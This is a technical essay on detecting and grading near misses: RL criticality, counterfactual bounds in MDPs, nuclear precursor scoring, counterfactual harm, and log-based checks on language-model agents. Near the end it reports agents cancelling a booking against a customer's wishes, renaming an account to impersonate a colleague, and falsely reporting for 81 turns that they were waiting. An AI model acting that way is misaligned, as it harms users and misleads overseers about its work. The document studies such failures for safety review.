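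This is too slow to do while the agent is running, so they pair it with a proxy that is quick to compute. The proxy comes from research on adversarial attacks, where an attacker wants to know when a wrong action does the most damage. For an agent trained with the A3C algorithm, which outputs action probabilities, the proxy is the difference between the largest and smallest log probability. For one trained with APE-X, which estimates Q values, it is the highest Q minus the lowest. They ran 1,000 episodes for each combination of game and agent, and measured the proxy and the true criticality at one moment per episode, for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. For each proxy value, they then calculated a level that the true criticality stays below in 95% of cases.

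The safety margin is the largest n for which that level stays within a loss the user is willing to accept. It is roughly the number of mistakes in a row that the agent can afford. (A short precursor, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), builds the 5% chance of a larger loss into the definition itself.)

The method was tested on Pong and on Beamrider, a shooting game. On data not used in the calculation, the 95% level held between 93% and 100% of the time. In 100 episodes of Beamrider, with an accepted loss of 1, the A3C agent's margin averaged 9.2 random actions over whole episodes and 2.5 just before it was destroyed. For the APE-X agent, the figures were 4.7 and 2.0.

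The proxy was in its top 5% just before 47% of the A3C agent's deaths and 22% of the APE-X agent's. Flagging a random 5% of moments would have caught about 5% of deaths, so the proxy does detect danger. The paper suggests that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the deaths, but the experiment didn't test this because nobody intervened. A warning one step before destruction may come too late to help.

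True criticality is low when the agent's own action is already the fatal one, because random actions are no worse. This limits its use for detecting near misses like the careless driver's, where the driver's own action was the bad part. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that the proxy is still high in such cases because the agent has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. That argument would not apply to an agent that has never learned that reading a message is dangerous.

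The random actions also have equal probability, even those the agent is unlikely to choose. If two agents differ only in how often they press the wrong button at this moment, the one that presses it more often has a lower true criticality because its own policy already does worse, even though its near-miss probability is higher.

### What the episode revealed

Suppose serious harm carries a penalty of 100 points and follows action a with probability 0.1 and action b with probability 0.4. Then Q(a) is −10, Q(b) is −40, and the gap between them is 30. The gap is the same before and after an episode, however the episode ends. Bareinboim and colleagues accordingly place reinforcement learning at the intervention level of Pearl's hierarchy, and the question "What if I had acted differently?" one level higher.

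In the warehouse example, the robot can't see the trolley, so each corridor has a 50% chance of a crash and the gap in value between the two corridors is zero. A detector based on value gaps would never flag a trip there, even though every safe trip would have ended in a crash if the robot had taken the other corridor.

Grushin and colleagues assume that the games they tested are deterministic. When their slow calculation reloads a saved moment and tries other actions, nothing else can change, so each run shows what would have happened in that same episode. In a game with chance events, they recommend also averaging the unchanged policy's results over many runs, and the result is then a forecast. The proxy is a forecast in every game, since it uses only what the agent had observed by time t.

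To get a verdict on one episode in an environment with chance events, a reviewer has to carry out abduction, and for that the MDP needs equations. One can write it as a structural causal model (SCM) with

S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), U(t)),

where U(t) stands for the chance factors at step t. The transition probabilities restrict f and the distribution of U(t) without determining them, as with the two warehouses.

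### The Gumbel-max model

Most work on counterfactuals in MDPs fills this gap by choosing one particular model. The usual choice is the Gumbel-max SCM, which Oberst and Sontag proposed in 2019. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give its equation as

S(t+1) = the state s with the largest log P(s | S(t), A(t)) + G(s, t).

Each G(s, t) is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. A computer produces each draw as −log(−log r), where r is a random number between 0 and 1. With Gumbel draws, each state is selected with exactly its transition probability. The same method can choose a language model's next word.

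Abduction then means finding values of G that are consistent with the record. The simple method, rejection sampling, works as it did with simulator seeds, by drawing many sets of values and keeping those that reproduce the record. Top-down sampling doesn't need to discard any sets. It draws the highest total first, assigns it to the state that actually followed, and draws the other totals below it. The reviewer then puts the resulting values of G into the same equation with another action and sees which state has the highest total.

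Take the case with harm at 0.1 under a and 0.4 under b. The agent did a and the episode ended safely. Suppose one draw gives 0.2 for "safe" and 1.5 for "harm":

| Action | Total for "safe" | Total for "harm" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (as happened) | log 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.09 | log 0.1 + 1.5 = −0.80 | safe |
| b | log 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.31 | log 0.4 + 1.5 = 0.58 | harm |

This draw matches the record and leads to harm under b. Of 1,000 draws, about 900 match the record and 300 of those lead to harm under b, so the estimated probability of harm under b, given the record, is 0.333.

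That is the lowest probability of sufficiency the data allow. In the equation, only the difference D between the two Gumbel values matters. Action a leads to harm when D is above log 9, or 2.20, and action b leads to harm when D is above log 1.5, or 0.41. Any draw that is harmful under a is therefore also harmful under b. This is the monotonicity assumption from the earlier discussion of bounds, which gives that minimum.

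| Model of the chance factors | Chance that b would have caused harm |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.333 |
| Separate, independent noise for each action | 0.4 |
| Harm under a and harm under b never coincide | 0.444 |

All three models reproduce the observed rates of 0.1 and 0.4. With only two outcomes, Gumbel-max always gives the lowest possible probability that the other action would have caused harm. In the warehouse with the trolley, both thresholds are zero, so after every safe trip Gumbel-max incorrectly predicts that the other corridor would also have been safe.

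The same tendency to assume that as little as possible would have changed is cautious when someone claims to have found a repair, but reckless when someone rules out a near miss. If the agent did b and caused harm, Gumbel-max gives a 75% chance that a would have avoided it, the lowest value in the possible range of 75% to 100%.

The Gumbel-max model is harder to predict when there are three or more outcomes. In an example from Lally and colleagues, state 0 leads to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and state 1 leads to states 0 and 2 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The recorded step went from state 0 to state 1. If the step had started from state 1 instead, Gumbel-max would put the probability of reaching state 2 at 0.65 rather than 0.6, although nothing in the record distinguishes state 2 from state 0.

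### Bounds over every compatible model

Lally and colleagues prefer to compute the answer under every SCM that fits the transition probabilities, and report the lowest and highest values. They treat each value of the chance factor as a complete table that lists the next state for every combination of state and action. Each row of the warehouse table was a small example, since it gave a result for both corridors on one kind of day. An SCM then assigns a probability to each complete table. Among the tables that match the recorded step, the counterfactual probability is the share that also give the result in question for the alternative action.

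Searching all these models directly is infeasible. A 4 × 4 grid with four moves has 64 combinations of state and action and 16 possible next states, so there are 16^64 tables, or about 10^77. Lally and colleagues proved that the search always reduces to short formulas. Without further assumptions, these formulas are the earlier bounds on the probability of sufficiency, extended from harm to any result. The probability of the step that took place, w, replaces 1 − p, the chance that the action taken does no harm, and q becomes the ordinary probability of the result under the alternative. The bounds can be uninformative when the recorded step was unlikely. With w = 0.4 and q = 0.4, they run from 0 to 1.

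Two further assumptions narrow the bounds. Under counterfactual stability, the result can switch from the recorded one to another only if the alternative action makes that other result relatively more likely. Under counterfactual monotonicity, which differs from the monotonicity used above, the counterfactual probability of the state that occurred can't fall below its ordinary probability, and the counterfactual probability of a state that could have occurred but didn't can't rise above its ordinary probability.

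Both assumptions seem reasonable, but together they rule out much of what a near-miss detector looks for, which is serious harm that could have occurred but didn't. In the case of 0.1 and 0.4, the second assumption cuts the range from 0.333–0.444 to 0.333–0.4, so the estimated chance of harm can never exceed the ordinary forecast of 0.4. In the warehouse with the trolley, stability alone puts the chance of a crash in the right corridor at zero, even though a safe trip on the left makes that crash certain. Both assumptions forbid this kind of inference.

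Lally and colleagues also give formulas that don't use these assumptions. Dropping both assumptions widened the average range from 0.08 to 0.10 on a grid where moves succeed 90% of the time, from 0.55 to 0.65 where they succeed 40% of the time, and hardly at all in their simulation of sepsis patients. These averages may understate the difference, because they leave out results with an upper bound of zero, and stability works by setting upper bounds to zero. Even so, there is good reason to leave the assumptions out of a near-miss detector.

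### Policies for the worst model

Counterfactual policy search uses the inferred chance factors to look for actions that would have done better in a recorded episode. The name comes from the subtitle of Buesing and colleagues' *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda: Counterfactually-guided policy search* (2018). Tsirtsis and colleagues later used Gumbel-max to find sequences of actions that would have produced more reward than the recorded ones. Lally and colleagues search for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the compatible models.

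In each environment, this policy was compared with the Gumbel-max policy on 100 recorded paths. Two of the environments are versions of a grid with a dangerous square near the middle. In Frozen Lake the agent must avoid holes, and in the aircraft environment it must avoid another plane. The table gives the average reward under the worst compatible model.

| Environment | Policy from the bounds | Policy from Gumbel-max |
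|---|---|---|
| Grid, moves succeed 90% of the time | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, moves succeed 40% of the time | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 |

The first policy maximises the quantity reported in the table, so it necessarily scores highest, and the size of the gaps is more informative than the ranking. In the sepsis environment, a change of treatment that looks like an improvement under Gumbel-max may not help under another model that fits the same data. The formulas were also 4 to 251 times faster than sampling Gumbel values.

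One path the researchers examined more closely was a near miss, which they called "almost catastrophic" because the agent narrowly avoided the dangerous state. On the grid where moves succeed 40% of the time, the policy based on the bounds mostly kept to the recorded actions, and its lowest total in any simulated run was 14. The Gumbel-max policy departed from the recorded path to seek a better result, and its lowest total was −598. Following it could have led the agent into the disaster it had just escaped. In the aircraft environment, however, the researchers use "almost catastrophic" for a path that ends in a collision.

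Gumbel-max did well in another of their tests, which used paths recorded under one policy to predict the average reward of a different policy. On the noisier grid, the bounds contained the true value and the Gumbel-max estimate was close to it. But any model that fits the transition probabilities will pass this test, because it checks only averages and can't show whether a model is right about a single episode. In the example with harm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, Gumbel-max predicts that b would have caused harm in 300 of the 900 safe episodes and all 100 harmful ones, 400 in total. The most alarming model also predicts harm in 400 episodes, but all of them are from the safe group.

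### When the probabilities are estimates

The 2025 work assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Its successor, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), instead uses recorded paths to put a confidence interval around each transition probability. It then finds the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities over all values in the intervals and all causal models. If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities with 90% confidence, the final bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

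The results show which problems more data can fix. For the grid where moves succeed 90% of the time, the results also bound the reward that an optimal policy would have earned on 100 recorded paths. The true average was 333.

| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 |
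| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |

A hundred times more data narrows the range from 215 points to 148. In the last row, 138 points come from not knowing the causal model, and adding more paths would never remove them.

They also look for the smallest repair, the fewest changed actions that would have raised the expected reward above a threshold under every model. In one example, the agent had walked into a fire. Changing one action so that the agent stepped back towards the start avoided the fire on most simulated paths, but none reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% of the paths reached the goal. Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed, so its caution about repairs with two outcomes does not carry over to larger problems.

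### Reversing the search

Lally and colleagues note that their method also works in reverse. For an episode that went well, it can find the fewest changed actions that would have pushed the reward below the threshold. This is a way to detect near misses, with the margin measured as the number of changed actions. They describe the reversal in two lines and do not test it in any of their five evaluations.

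The calculation would run as follows. Let h(s, t, k) be the highest chance of reaching serious harm from state s at time t, if the agent may depart from its recorded actions at most k more times. In a state of serious harm h is 1, and at the end of a harmless episode it is 0. Everywhere else,

h(s, t, k) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, t + 1, k′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and P̃ is the counterfactual probability at that step. The remaining allowance k′ equals k if a is the recorded action and k − 1 if it isn't. When k is 0, only the recorded action is allowed. A program starts at the last step and works backwards, so it never has to list the possible sequences. The margin is the smallest k for which h at the start exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%.

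Since P̃ is known only within bounds, the designer has to decide which end to use. Lally and colleagues choose the end most favourable to the agent, so their reversed search would report an episode only if a few changes would have led to a bad result under every compatible model. It would never report the warehouse with the trolley, because the same data also fit the warehouse with the oil leak, where the other corridor would have been safe. Repeating the search with the least favourable end gives a longer list of possible near misses. If an episode appears only on the longer list, a reviewer should look for further evidence, such as a camera image of the corridor.

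Lally and colleagues set the threshold on expected total reward, which can fall because of either one disaster or many small losses. Replacing the reward with the chance of reaching a harmful state, as in the formula above, avoids this problem, and they say their method can handle such goals. Counting changed actions has the same weakness as sparsity, noted earlier, because a slight change and an absurd one both count as one.

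Both papers assume that nothing outside the recorded state influenced both the action and the result. This is reasonable for a program that logs all its inputs, but doubtful for hospital records, where a doctor may have chosen a treatment because the patient looked worse than the measurements suggested.

### How errors grow over many steps

Loose bounds may still be informative for a single step, but they soon become uninformative over a chain of steps. If the chance of staying safe at each step after a change of action is between 0.95 and 1, the chance of staying safe through all of the first 20 steps is between 0.36 and 1. Lally and colleagues add assumptions because of this compounding. A detector without those assumptions has to keep its replays short.

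These models also lose information because they give each step its own chance factors, which the reviewer infers from that step alone. If the road is wet for a whole drive but wetness isn't part of the state, what the reviewer learns about the road from the first second of braking doesn't carry over to the next.

With Gumbel-max, the inferred luck also stops mattering as the replay moves away from the recorded path. Suppose a robot on a slippery grid tried to go forward at step 5 and slid left. The model assigns Gumbel values to particular squares, not to directions. If the replayed robot is several squares away by then, it can't reach any of the squares whose values can be inferred from the record. The model therefore draws fresh values, and the robot slides with the usual probabilities, even if the real cause was a tilt of the whole floor. A replay that starts as a counterfactual thus becomes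 a forecast, usually with no sign of this in the output. Modelling the chance factor as a push in some direction would fix this, but it requires knowing that the floor affects the robot in this way.

All these methods also need a finite list of states. For camera images or the contents of a computer's file system, developers train a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. Grushin and colleagues suggest that world models could provide better criticality scores because they can account for several mistakes in a row.

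World models add their own prediction errors. If a model gets the next state wrong 1% of the time and never recovers, only 37% of its replays are still correct after 100 steps. For a continuous quantity such as position, suppose each step adds an error of 1 cm and enlarges the existing error by 10%. After 30 steps the error is 1.6 m, which is most of the 1.93 m by which the first car missed the obstacle. The errors will often be larger in near-miss detection than in ordinary use, because a model trained on a competent agent's behaviour has little data on serious mistakes, and a detector uses it mostly to simulate them.

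Abduction can remove part of a world model's error when the chance factor is added to the prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a car will lose 0.6 m/s in the next tenth of a second, and the record shows that it lost 0.7. The reviewer attributes the difference of 0.1 to chance and applies the same 0.1 in the replay. With the recorded actions, the replay reproduces the record exactly, however poor the model is. With slightly different actions, much of the model's error cancels out. The correction relies on the assumption that the difference would have been the same under the other action. If the model was wrong because its training data included no hard braking, the error depends on the braking, and a replay with gentler braking would carry over a correction that no longer applies.

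## Grading how bad it could have been

Replays and bounds can show that another action would probably have caused serious harm, but a reviewer with five hundred such episodes still has to decide which to examine first. To do that, the reviewer needs a grade that reflects both how bad the harm would have been and how much was in place to prevent it. US nuclear regulators have been computing such grades for over forty years.

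### Accident precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a reactor core. Core damage happens when the fuel overheats for lack of cooling. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage "if additional failures had occurred" (NRC, 1999).

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two scores. If something upset the plant, such as an emergency shutdown or the loss of power from the grid, analysts compute the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given the event. If nothing upset the plant but safety equipment was out of order, they compute how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a broken pump raises the expected rate of core damage from 1 to 5 per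 100,000 years of operation and stays broken for three months. The increase is 4 × 10^-5 per year × 0.25 years = 10^-5. When an event involves both an upset and a fault, analysts use the higher score.

| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 10^-6 or more | precursor |
| 10^-4 or more | important precursor |
| 10^-3 or more | significant precursor, which NRC reports to Congress |

For upsets, the lowest threshold can be higher than 10^-6, because the score must also reach what that plant would get for permanently losing its main supply of cooling water or its condenser. This excludes routine shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked.

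In February 1996 a transformer at the Catawba 2 reactor shorted out during a storm and cut the plant off from the grid. The reactor was already shut down but still hot. Both emergency diesel generators started, but a breaker failed to close, so one of the emergency circuits had no power until operators closed the breaker 2 hours and 25 minutes later. The core was unharmed. The NRC scored the event at 2 × 10^-3, or 1 in 500.

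By July 2024 only one later event had reached 10^-3, the 2002 discovery of a badly degraded reactor vessel head and other faults at Davis-Besse. The highest score on the list, 0.4, is for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry. An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling. Scores this old are rough, since the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports that the models used for the assessments of 1969 to 1981 were "acknowledged to be less than adequate".

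The scores can still be roughly checked against the accident record. Scores for the significant precursors from 1973 to 2002 add up to about 1.0, including 0.7 from Browns Ferry and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco. If the scores were right, about one event of this kind should have ended in core damage during those years. One did, at Three Mile Island, and NRC leaves it off the list because it was an actual core damage accident. But a single accident would also fit a true total several times larger or smaller.

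### Failure memory

Suppose an initiating fault has occurred and two barriers remain between it and core damage. The first fails with probability 0.02 and the second with probability 0.05. If they fail independently, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, which just meets the threshold for a significant precursor.

Both barriers held. If an analyst treated that outcome as certain, this event and every other event that ended safely would score zero. NRC analysts therefore use what their handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), calls the "failure memory approach". They keep every failure that occurred, but treat a barrier that held as if it could still have failed with its usual probability.

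| After the initiating fault | First barrier | Second barrier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both barriers held | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| The first failed, the second held | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The first held, the second failed | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

Failure memory holds the failures fixed and resamples the successes, much as an analyst can resample the first car's road surface. The score is a conditional probability based on only part of the record. It measures how much protection was left after the failures, but not whether any particular small change would have damaged the core that day.

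Deciding what counts as a failure can require counterfactual reasoning. If a pump develops a slow oil leak during a short test, analysts following the handbook must work out whether it would have run out of oil before it had run for as long as an accident would require. If so, they record a failure, even though the pump ran throughout the test. They also consider evidence found after the event. In one of NRC's examples, a reactor shuts down and a backup pump isn't needed. Twenty days later the pump fails a test, and engineers find that it wouldn't have worked on the day of the shutdown either, so analysts count it as failed in that event.

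### When barriers share a cause

The figure of 0.001 assumes that the two barriers fail independently. If half of the first barrier's failures come from a maintenance error, with probability 0.01, that also disables the second barrier, the chance that both fail rises to about 0.0104. This is about ten times the earlier figure, although each barrier still fails as often as before. Once the first barrier has failed, the chance that the second fails too is 0.0104/0.02, or 52%, instead of 5%. Without any information about shared causes, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02, given the two failure rates.

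The handbook gives a realistic example with three diesel generators, each with a 0.0268 probability of failing to keep running. The probability that all three fail with a shared cause involved is 1.05 × 10^-4. Once one has failed, the probability of losing the other two through a shared cause is that figure divided by 0.0268, or 3.9 × 10^-3. If the other two failed independently, the probability would be only 0.0268², or about 7 × 10^-4. In NRC's software, analysts have to mark the failed generator as "TRUE" to trigger this update, because entering a failure probability of 1.0 leaves the shared-cause probabilities unchanged.

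After such a failure, a plant's owner may test the other generators, find that they work, and argue that there was no shared cause. NRC doesn't lower the score. It reasons that shared failures are unlikely even after one generator has failed, so the other generators will normally pass, and crediting those tests would hide a small but important risk. This ignores evidence about the risk on that day, because a generator that has just passed a demanding test is less likely to have had the fault. The rule makes more sense if its purpose is to grade the maintenance that led to the failure, because that maintenance could as easily have disabled the other two generators.

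### Downward counterfactual search

A precursor score can cover only accidents in the plant's risk model. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (Woo, 2019) offers a way to look for disasters that nobody has modelled. It starts from the downward counterfactual, an imagined version of the past in which things turned out worse.

The search begins with a notable historical event. One person suggests a change that would have made the loss about 10% larger, another suggests a change that would have made it larger still, and the group continues until nobody can think of another plausible step. Woo recommends taking turns round a table, because some analysts are much better than others at imagining disasters. At a workshop in Singapore in 2019, participants did this for the 2016 earthquake in Ecuador. They discussed how well the bridges could withstand earthquakes, and what would have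 happened if the government had not called in the army to help with the rescue.

Woo also traces a path to the attacks of 11 September 2001, starting from October 1999, when a pilot deliberately crashed an EgyptAir flight from New York into the Atlantic. The loss would have been greater if the plane had come down near the coast and killed people in boats, greater again if it had hit Queens, and greater still if the pilot had turned back and flown into a Manhattan skyscraper. Woo concludes that the attacks were conceivable beforehand. But he built this path already knowing about the attacks, and its last step raises the loss by far more than 10%. An analyst in 2000 could have imagined many other disasters from the same crash and would have had little basis for choosing which one to prepare for.

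A general objection is that there is no natural point at which to stop imagining further steps. If people continue "until nobody can think of another plausible step", the result depends on who is taking part and how tired they are. The best reply is to weight each path by its probability. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) does this by giving each historical event a list of counterfactual losses, C1, C2, C3 and so on, with probabilities p1, p2, p3 and so on. An insurer can combine this list with those for other events.

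Woo's example with the firmest numbers is the East Bay Hills wildfire of October 1991 in California, which destroyed more than 3,800 homes, killed 25 people and cost insurers $2.7 billion. Firefighters contained it only when the hot, dry wind changed. He puts the chance that the wind would have lasted another half-day at a few percent, a figure that can be estimated from decades of weather records. He doesn't estimate the resulting loss, but says it would have been far above $2.7 billion. A $10 billion loss with a probability of 3%, for example, would add $300 million to the expected loss.

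Weighting each loss by its probability gives the search a stopping point if probabilities fall faster than losses grow. Suppose each step raises the loss by 10% and has a 50% chance of happening, given the steps before it. Eight steps more than double the loss, but the whole path has a probability of only 1 in 256. Each extra step multiplies the weighted loss by 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, so remote paths soon stop mattering. If each step had a 95% chance, the factor would be 1.045, so the most remote paths would matter most and the answer would depend on where the group stopped searching.

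The reply also needs reasonably reliable probabilities. In 1994 hijackers planned to fly an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower, and French commandos stormed the plane after an informant revealed the plan. Woo puts the chance that the informant would have failed at 10% or more, but that figure is a judgement, with no data comparable to weather records to support it. For physical hazards, researchers can use simulation instead of imagination. After record floods in southeast England in the winter of 2013–14, researchers ran a climate model many times for the years 1981 to 2015. Woo reports that they found a 7% chance in any winter that at least one month would break the existing rainfall record.

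### Counterfactual harm

Core damage is a single kind of harm, and an insurer can count everything in dollars. An agent whose actions affect people in many ways needs a more general definition of harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) bases its definition on the common philosophical view that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it.

Let a be the action taken, y the outcome, and U(y) how good that outcome is for the person affected. Let a₀ be a default action to compare with, such as giving no treatment. Then

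harm = Σ P(y* would have followed a₀ | the record) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y* of the default action. The benefit uses U(y) − U(y*) instead. (In the full definition, U can also depend on the action and the circumstances.) Averaged over outcomes, benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between a and a₀.

Suppose half of all patients with some disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have recovered without it. Its expected harm is therefore 0.1, compared with 0 for treatment 1. Its expected benefit is also 0.1 higher (0.4 compared with 0.3), so the two treatments have the same survival rate despite the difference in harm.

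An agent can avoid harm by maximising U − λ × harm, where λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. Richens and colleagues tried this with aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug, using a model of how the dose affects symptoms that they took from an analysis of randomised trials. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the peak, a little less improvement buys a large reduction in harm:

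| Reduction in expected harm | Loss of expected improvement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 2% |

"Harm" here means only that a patient's symptoms would have improved more without the drug, so it excludes side effects. The result also depends on the model adding the same random term at every dose. That term cancels when one compares a patient on the drug with the same patient off it, which leaves variation in how the drug acts as the only source of harm. As with other counterfactuals, trials can't check this.

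Penalising variance in results does not have the same effect as penalising harm. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages a risky investment and finds a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes this trade, however strong the penalty. It changes the size of the investment or cancels it, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm is willing to make the trade. They also prove, under mild conditions, that any objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, but they do not show how likely such a change is.

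### A near miss as the mirror case

In a harmful episode, the action taken turned out worse than the default. In a near miss like the first car's, the action taken turned out better than some alternative b. The grade of the near miss is therefore the benefit of a over b:

grade = Σ P(y* would have followed b | the record) × max(0, U(y) − U(y*)).

If U is −1 for serious harm and 0 otherwise, this reduces to the probability that b would have caused serious harm in this episode. With a finer scale, it also reflects how bad the harm would have been.

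The finer scale can greatly change how episodes compare. Of the two drivers with the same average delay, the more erratic one was about twenty times as likely to crash. If we measure a crash's severity by the square of the impact speed, which is proportional to the energy, and average the grade over each driver's possible delays, the erratic driver's grade is nearly sixty times the other's, because that driver would also hit the obstacle harder.

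We need the original definition, with attentive driving as the default, to grade the case of the driver who read a message on an empty road. That drive caused no harm, but its expected harm beforehand was positive.

### Harm as a constraint in training

*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) uses counterfactual harm to train simulated vehicles. A common way to train a safe agent is to penalise it for breaking a safety constraint and raise the penalty until the agent complies. But if a vehicle starts heading for a wall too fast to stop, no policy can prevent the collision, so the penalty rises without limit and disrupts learning.

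One method penalises a violation only to the extent that it is worse than what a default policy would have led to. For one vehicle, the default was to brake as hard as possible and hold the wheels still. At each step, the program replays the next few steps under the default policy, using the same random draws as the actual run, and uses a learned estimate for what would follow. The simulator's draws were available to the program, so it did not need to infer them from the outcome (abduction). Training aims to reduce this excess harm to zero, which is always possible because the agent could follow the default.

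Comparing averages would be a weaker requirement. Suppose braking leads to a collision on 10% of road surfaces and the learned policy collides on a different 10%. The averages are equal, but the harm constraint counts every collision by the learned policy because braking would have been safe on those surfaces.

Vaskov and colleagues compared ten constraints on two tasks, a rover on a track with uncertain grip and a lorry parking its trailer. Two constraints limited counterfactual harm, one by its size and the other by its probability. On the rover task, limiting the probability worked best, with harm in 2% of runs, compared with 3% to 10% for the eight constraints that did not limit counterfactual harm. On the lorry task, limiting the size worked best, with harm in 11% of runs, compared with 14% to 23% for the same eight. Neither approach did well on both tasks. Limiting the size led to harm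 in 5% of rover runs, and limiting the probability led to harm in 17% of lorry runs. The extra replays lengthened training by 5% and 25%.

The harm constraint doesn't use near misses. If the rover stops a centimetre from the wall, the run has no violation and so no harm. Replaying the run with a slightly worse policy instead of the safe default would reveal the near miss, but Vaskov and colleagues did not try this.

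### What to compare with

All these grades depend on the baseline. Suppose a doctor prescribes an old drug and the patient's health reaches 60 on a scale of 100. It would have reached 40 with no drug and 80 with the standard drug. The prescription was therefore a benefit of 20 compared with no drug, but a harm of 20 compared with the standard drug. Richens and colleagues choose the baseline to suit the question, such as a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging negligence.

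The default action itself can therefore never count as harmful. If the default is to do nothing, a nurse who ignores an alarm does not count as causing harm, even if the patient dies.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival definition that replaces the default action with a default level of utility. In the simplest case, an action is harmful if its outcome falls below that level and another available action would have led to a better outcome. Under this definition, the nurse who ignores the alarm does cause harm, but if the default level is 50, the doctor who prescribes the old drug does not.

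Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions, and that it can be computed only in small models, which excludes their own model of drug doses. They are defending a competing definition, so their examples are not a neutral test. Vaskov and colleagues prefer a default action for practical reasons: it is easy to tell a vehicle to brake, but setting an acceptable level of utility would require analyzing everything the vehicle could do. They add that settings with several agents or policies may need parts of the rival definition.

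A near-miss detector can use the level to decide which episodes count and the difference in utility to rank them. It already has to name an alternative action, and its definition includes a level because the harm has to be serious. If serious harm means health below 50, an episode that ended at 70 and would have ended at 20 is a near miss with a grade of 50, assuming the worse outcome was certain. An episode that ended at 52 and would have ended at 48 also counts, with a grade of only 4, but one that ended at 100 and would have ended at 55 doesn't. Reviewers who find that exclusion too strict can keep a second list of episodes with large potential losses that would have ended just above the level.

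## Near misses of language-model agents

Every grade in the last section requires an estimate of what would have happened under the alternative action. That estimate can be easier to make for a language model acting through tool calls than for a car. But it is harder to choose the alternative action and to predict how other people would have responded.

### How a software agent differs from a car

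A language-model agent that handles airline bookings either cancels a booking or leaves it alone, so physics can't measure how close it came to causing harm, as it can for a driver who might have braked slightly later. A reviewer can instead estimate this from the probabilities the agent gave to its possible next steps, as with the deleted backup folder.

A single tool call may also be impossible to undo. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks to change a cheap ticket. The airline's rules forbid this, so the agent cancels the flight against the customer's wishes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague a question in a simulated company. It renamed its chat account after that colleague, sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for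 a reply. Resetting the agent's memory to an earlier point would not restore the account name.

In other ways, software is easier to study than driving. Developers can record every word the agent reads and writes. They can also work out from the cancellation tool's code exactly what a wrong cancellation would do to the database, with no unknown like the grip of the road. The outcome is still uncertain when it depends on a person, such as a customer who may notice the mistake.

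### Looking for a check the agent skipped

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues at IBM (2026) built a detector for near misses in which an agent skips a required check but still reaches the correct result. They believe they were the first to study this kind, which they describe in *Near-Miss*. Suppose an airline allows cancellation with a refund within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel, saying they booked this morning. The agent can look up the booking date or cancel without checking. If the customer is right, both routes leave the database in the same correct state. The usual benchmarks compare the final database with the expected one, so they score both runs as successes.

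The detector uses ToolGuard, an earlier IBM system that turns company rules into program code. A language model reads the rules in advance and writes a guard for each tool that changes data. In normal use, the guard runs just before the tool and blocks any call that would break a rule. Rabinovich and colleagues run the guards only afterwards, on the log:

1. Find each call that changed data, such as a cancellation.
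2. Run the guard for that tool with the same inputs.
3. When the guard needs a fact, such as the booking date, search the earlier part of the log for a lookup that returned it.
4. If there was no such lookup, report a near miss.

The search is the difficult step because several lookups can supply the same fact. For example, a list of all the customer's bookings also shows when each one was made. A language model can search each log directly, or it can write a search program once, which people can check and correct. In either case, the customer's own statements don't count as a source.

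To test the search, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, half with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent and half with Kimi K2.5. By those labels, 7% of each agent's runs, or about 14, were near misses. In the table, precision is the share of reported near misses that were real, and recall is the share of real ones the detector reported. The first figure in each cell is for Claude's runs and the second is for Kimi's.

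| Search method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Program written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Program written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.41 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
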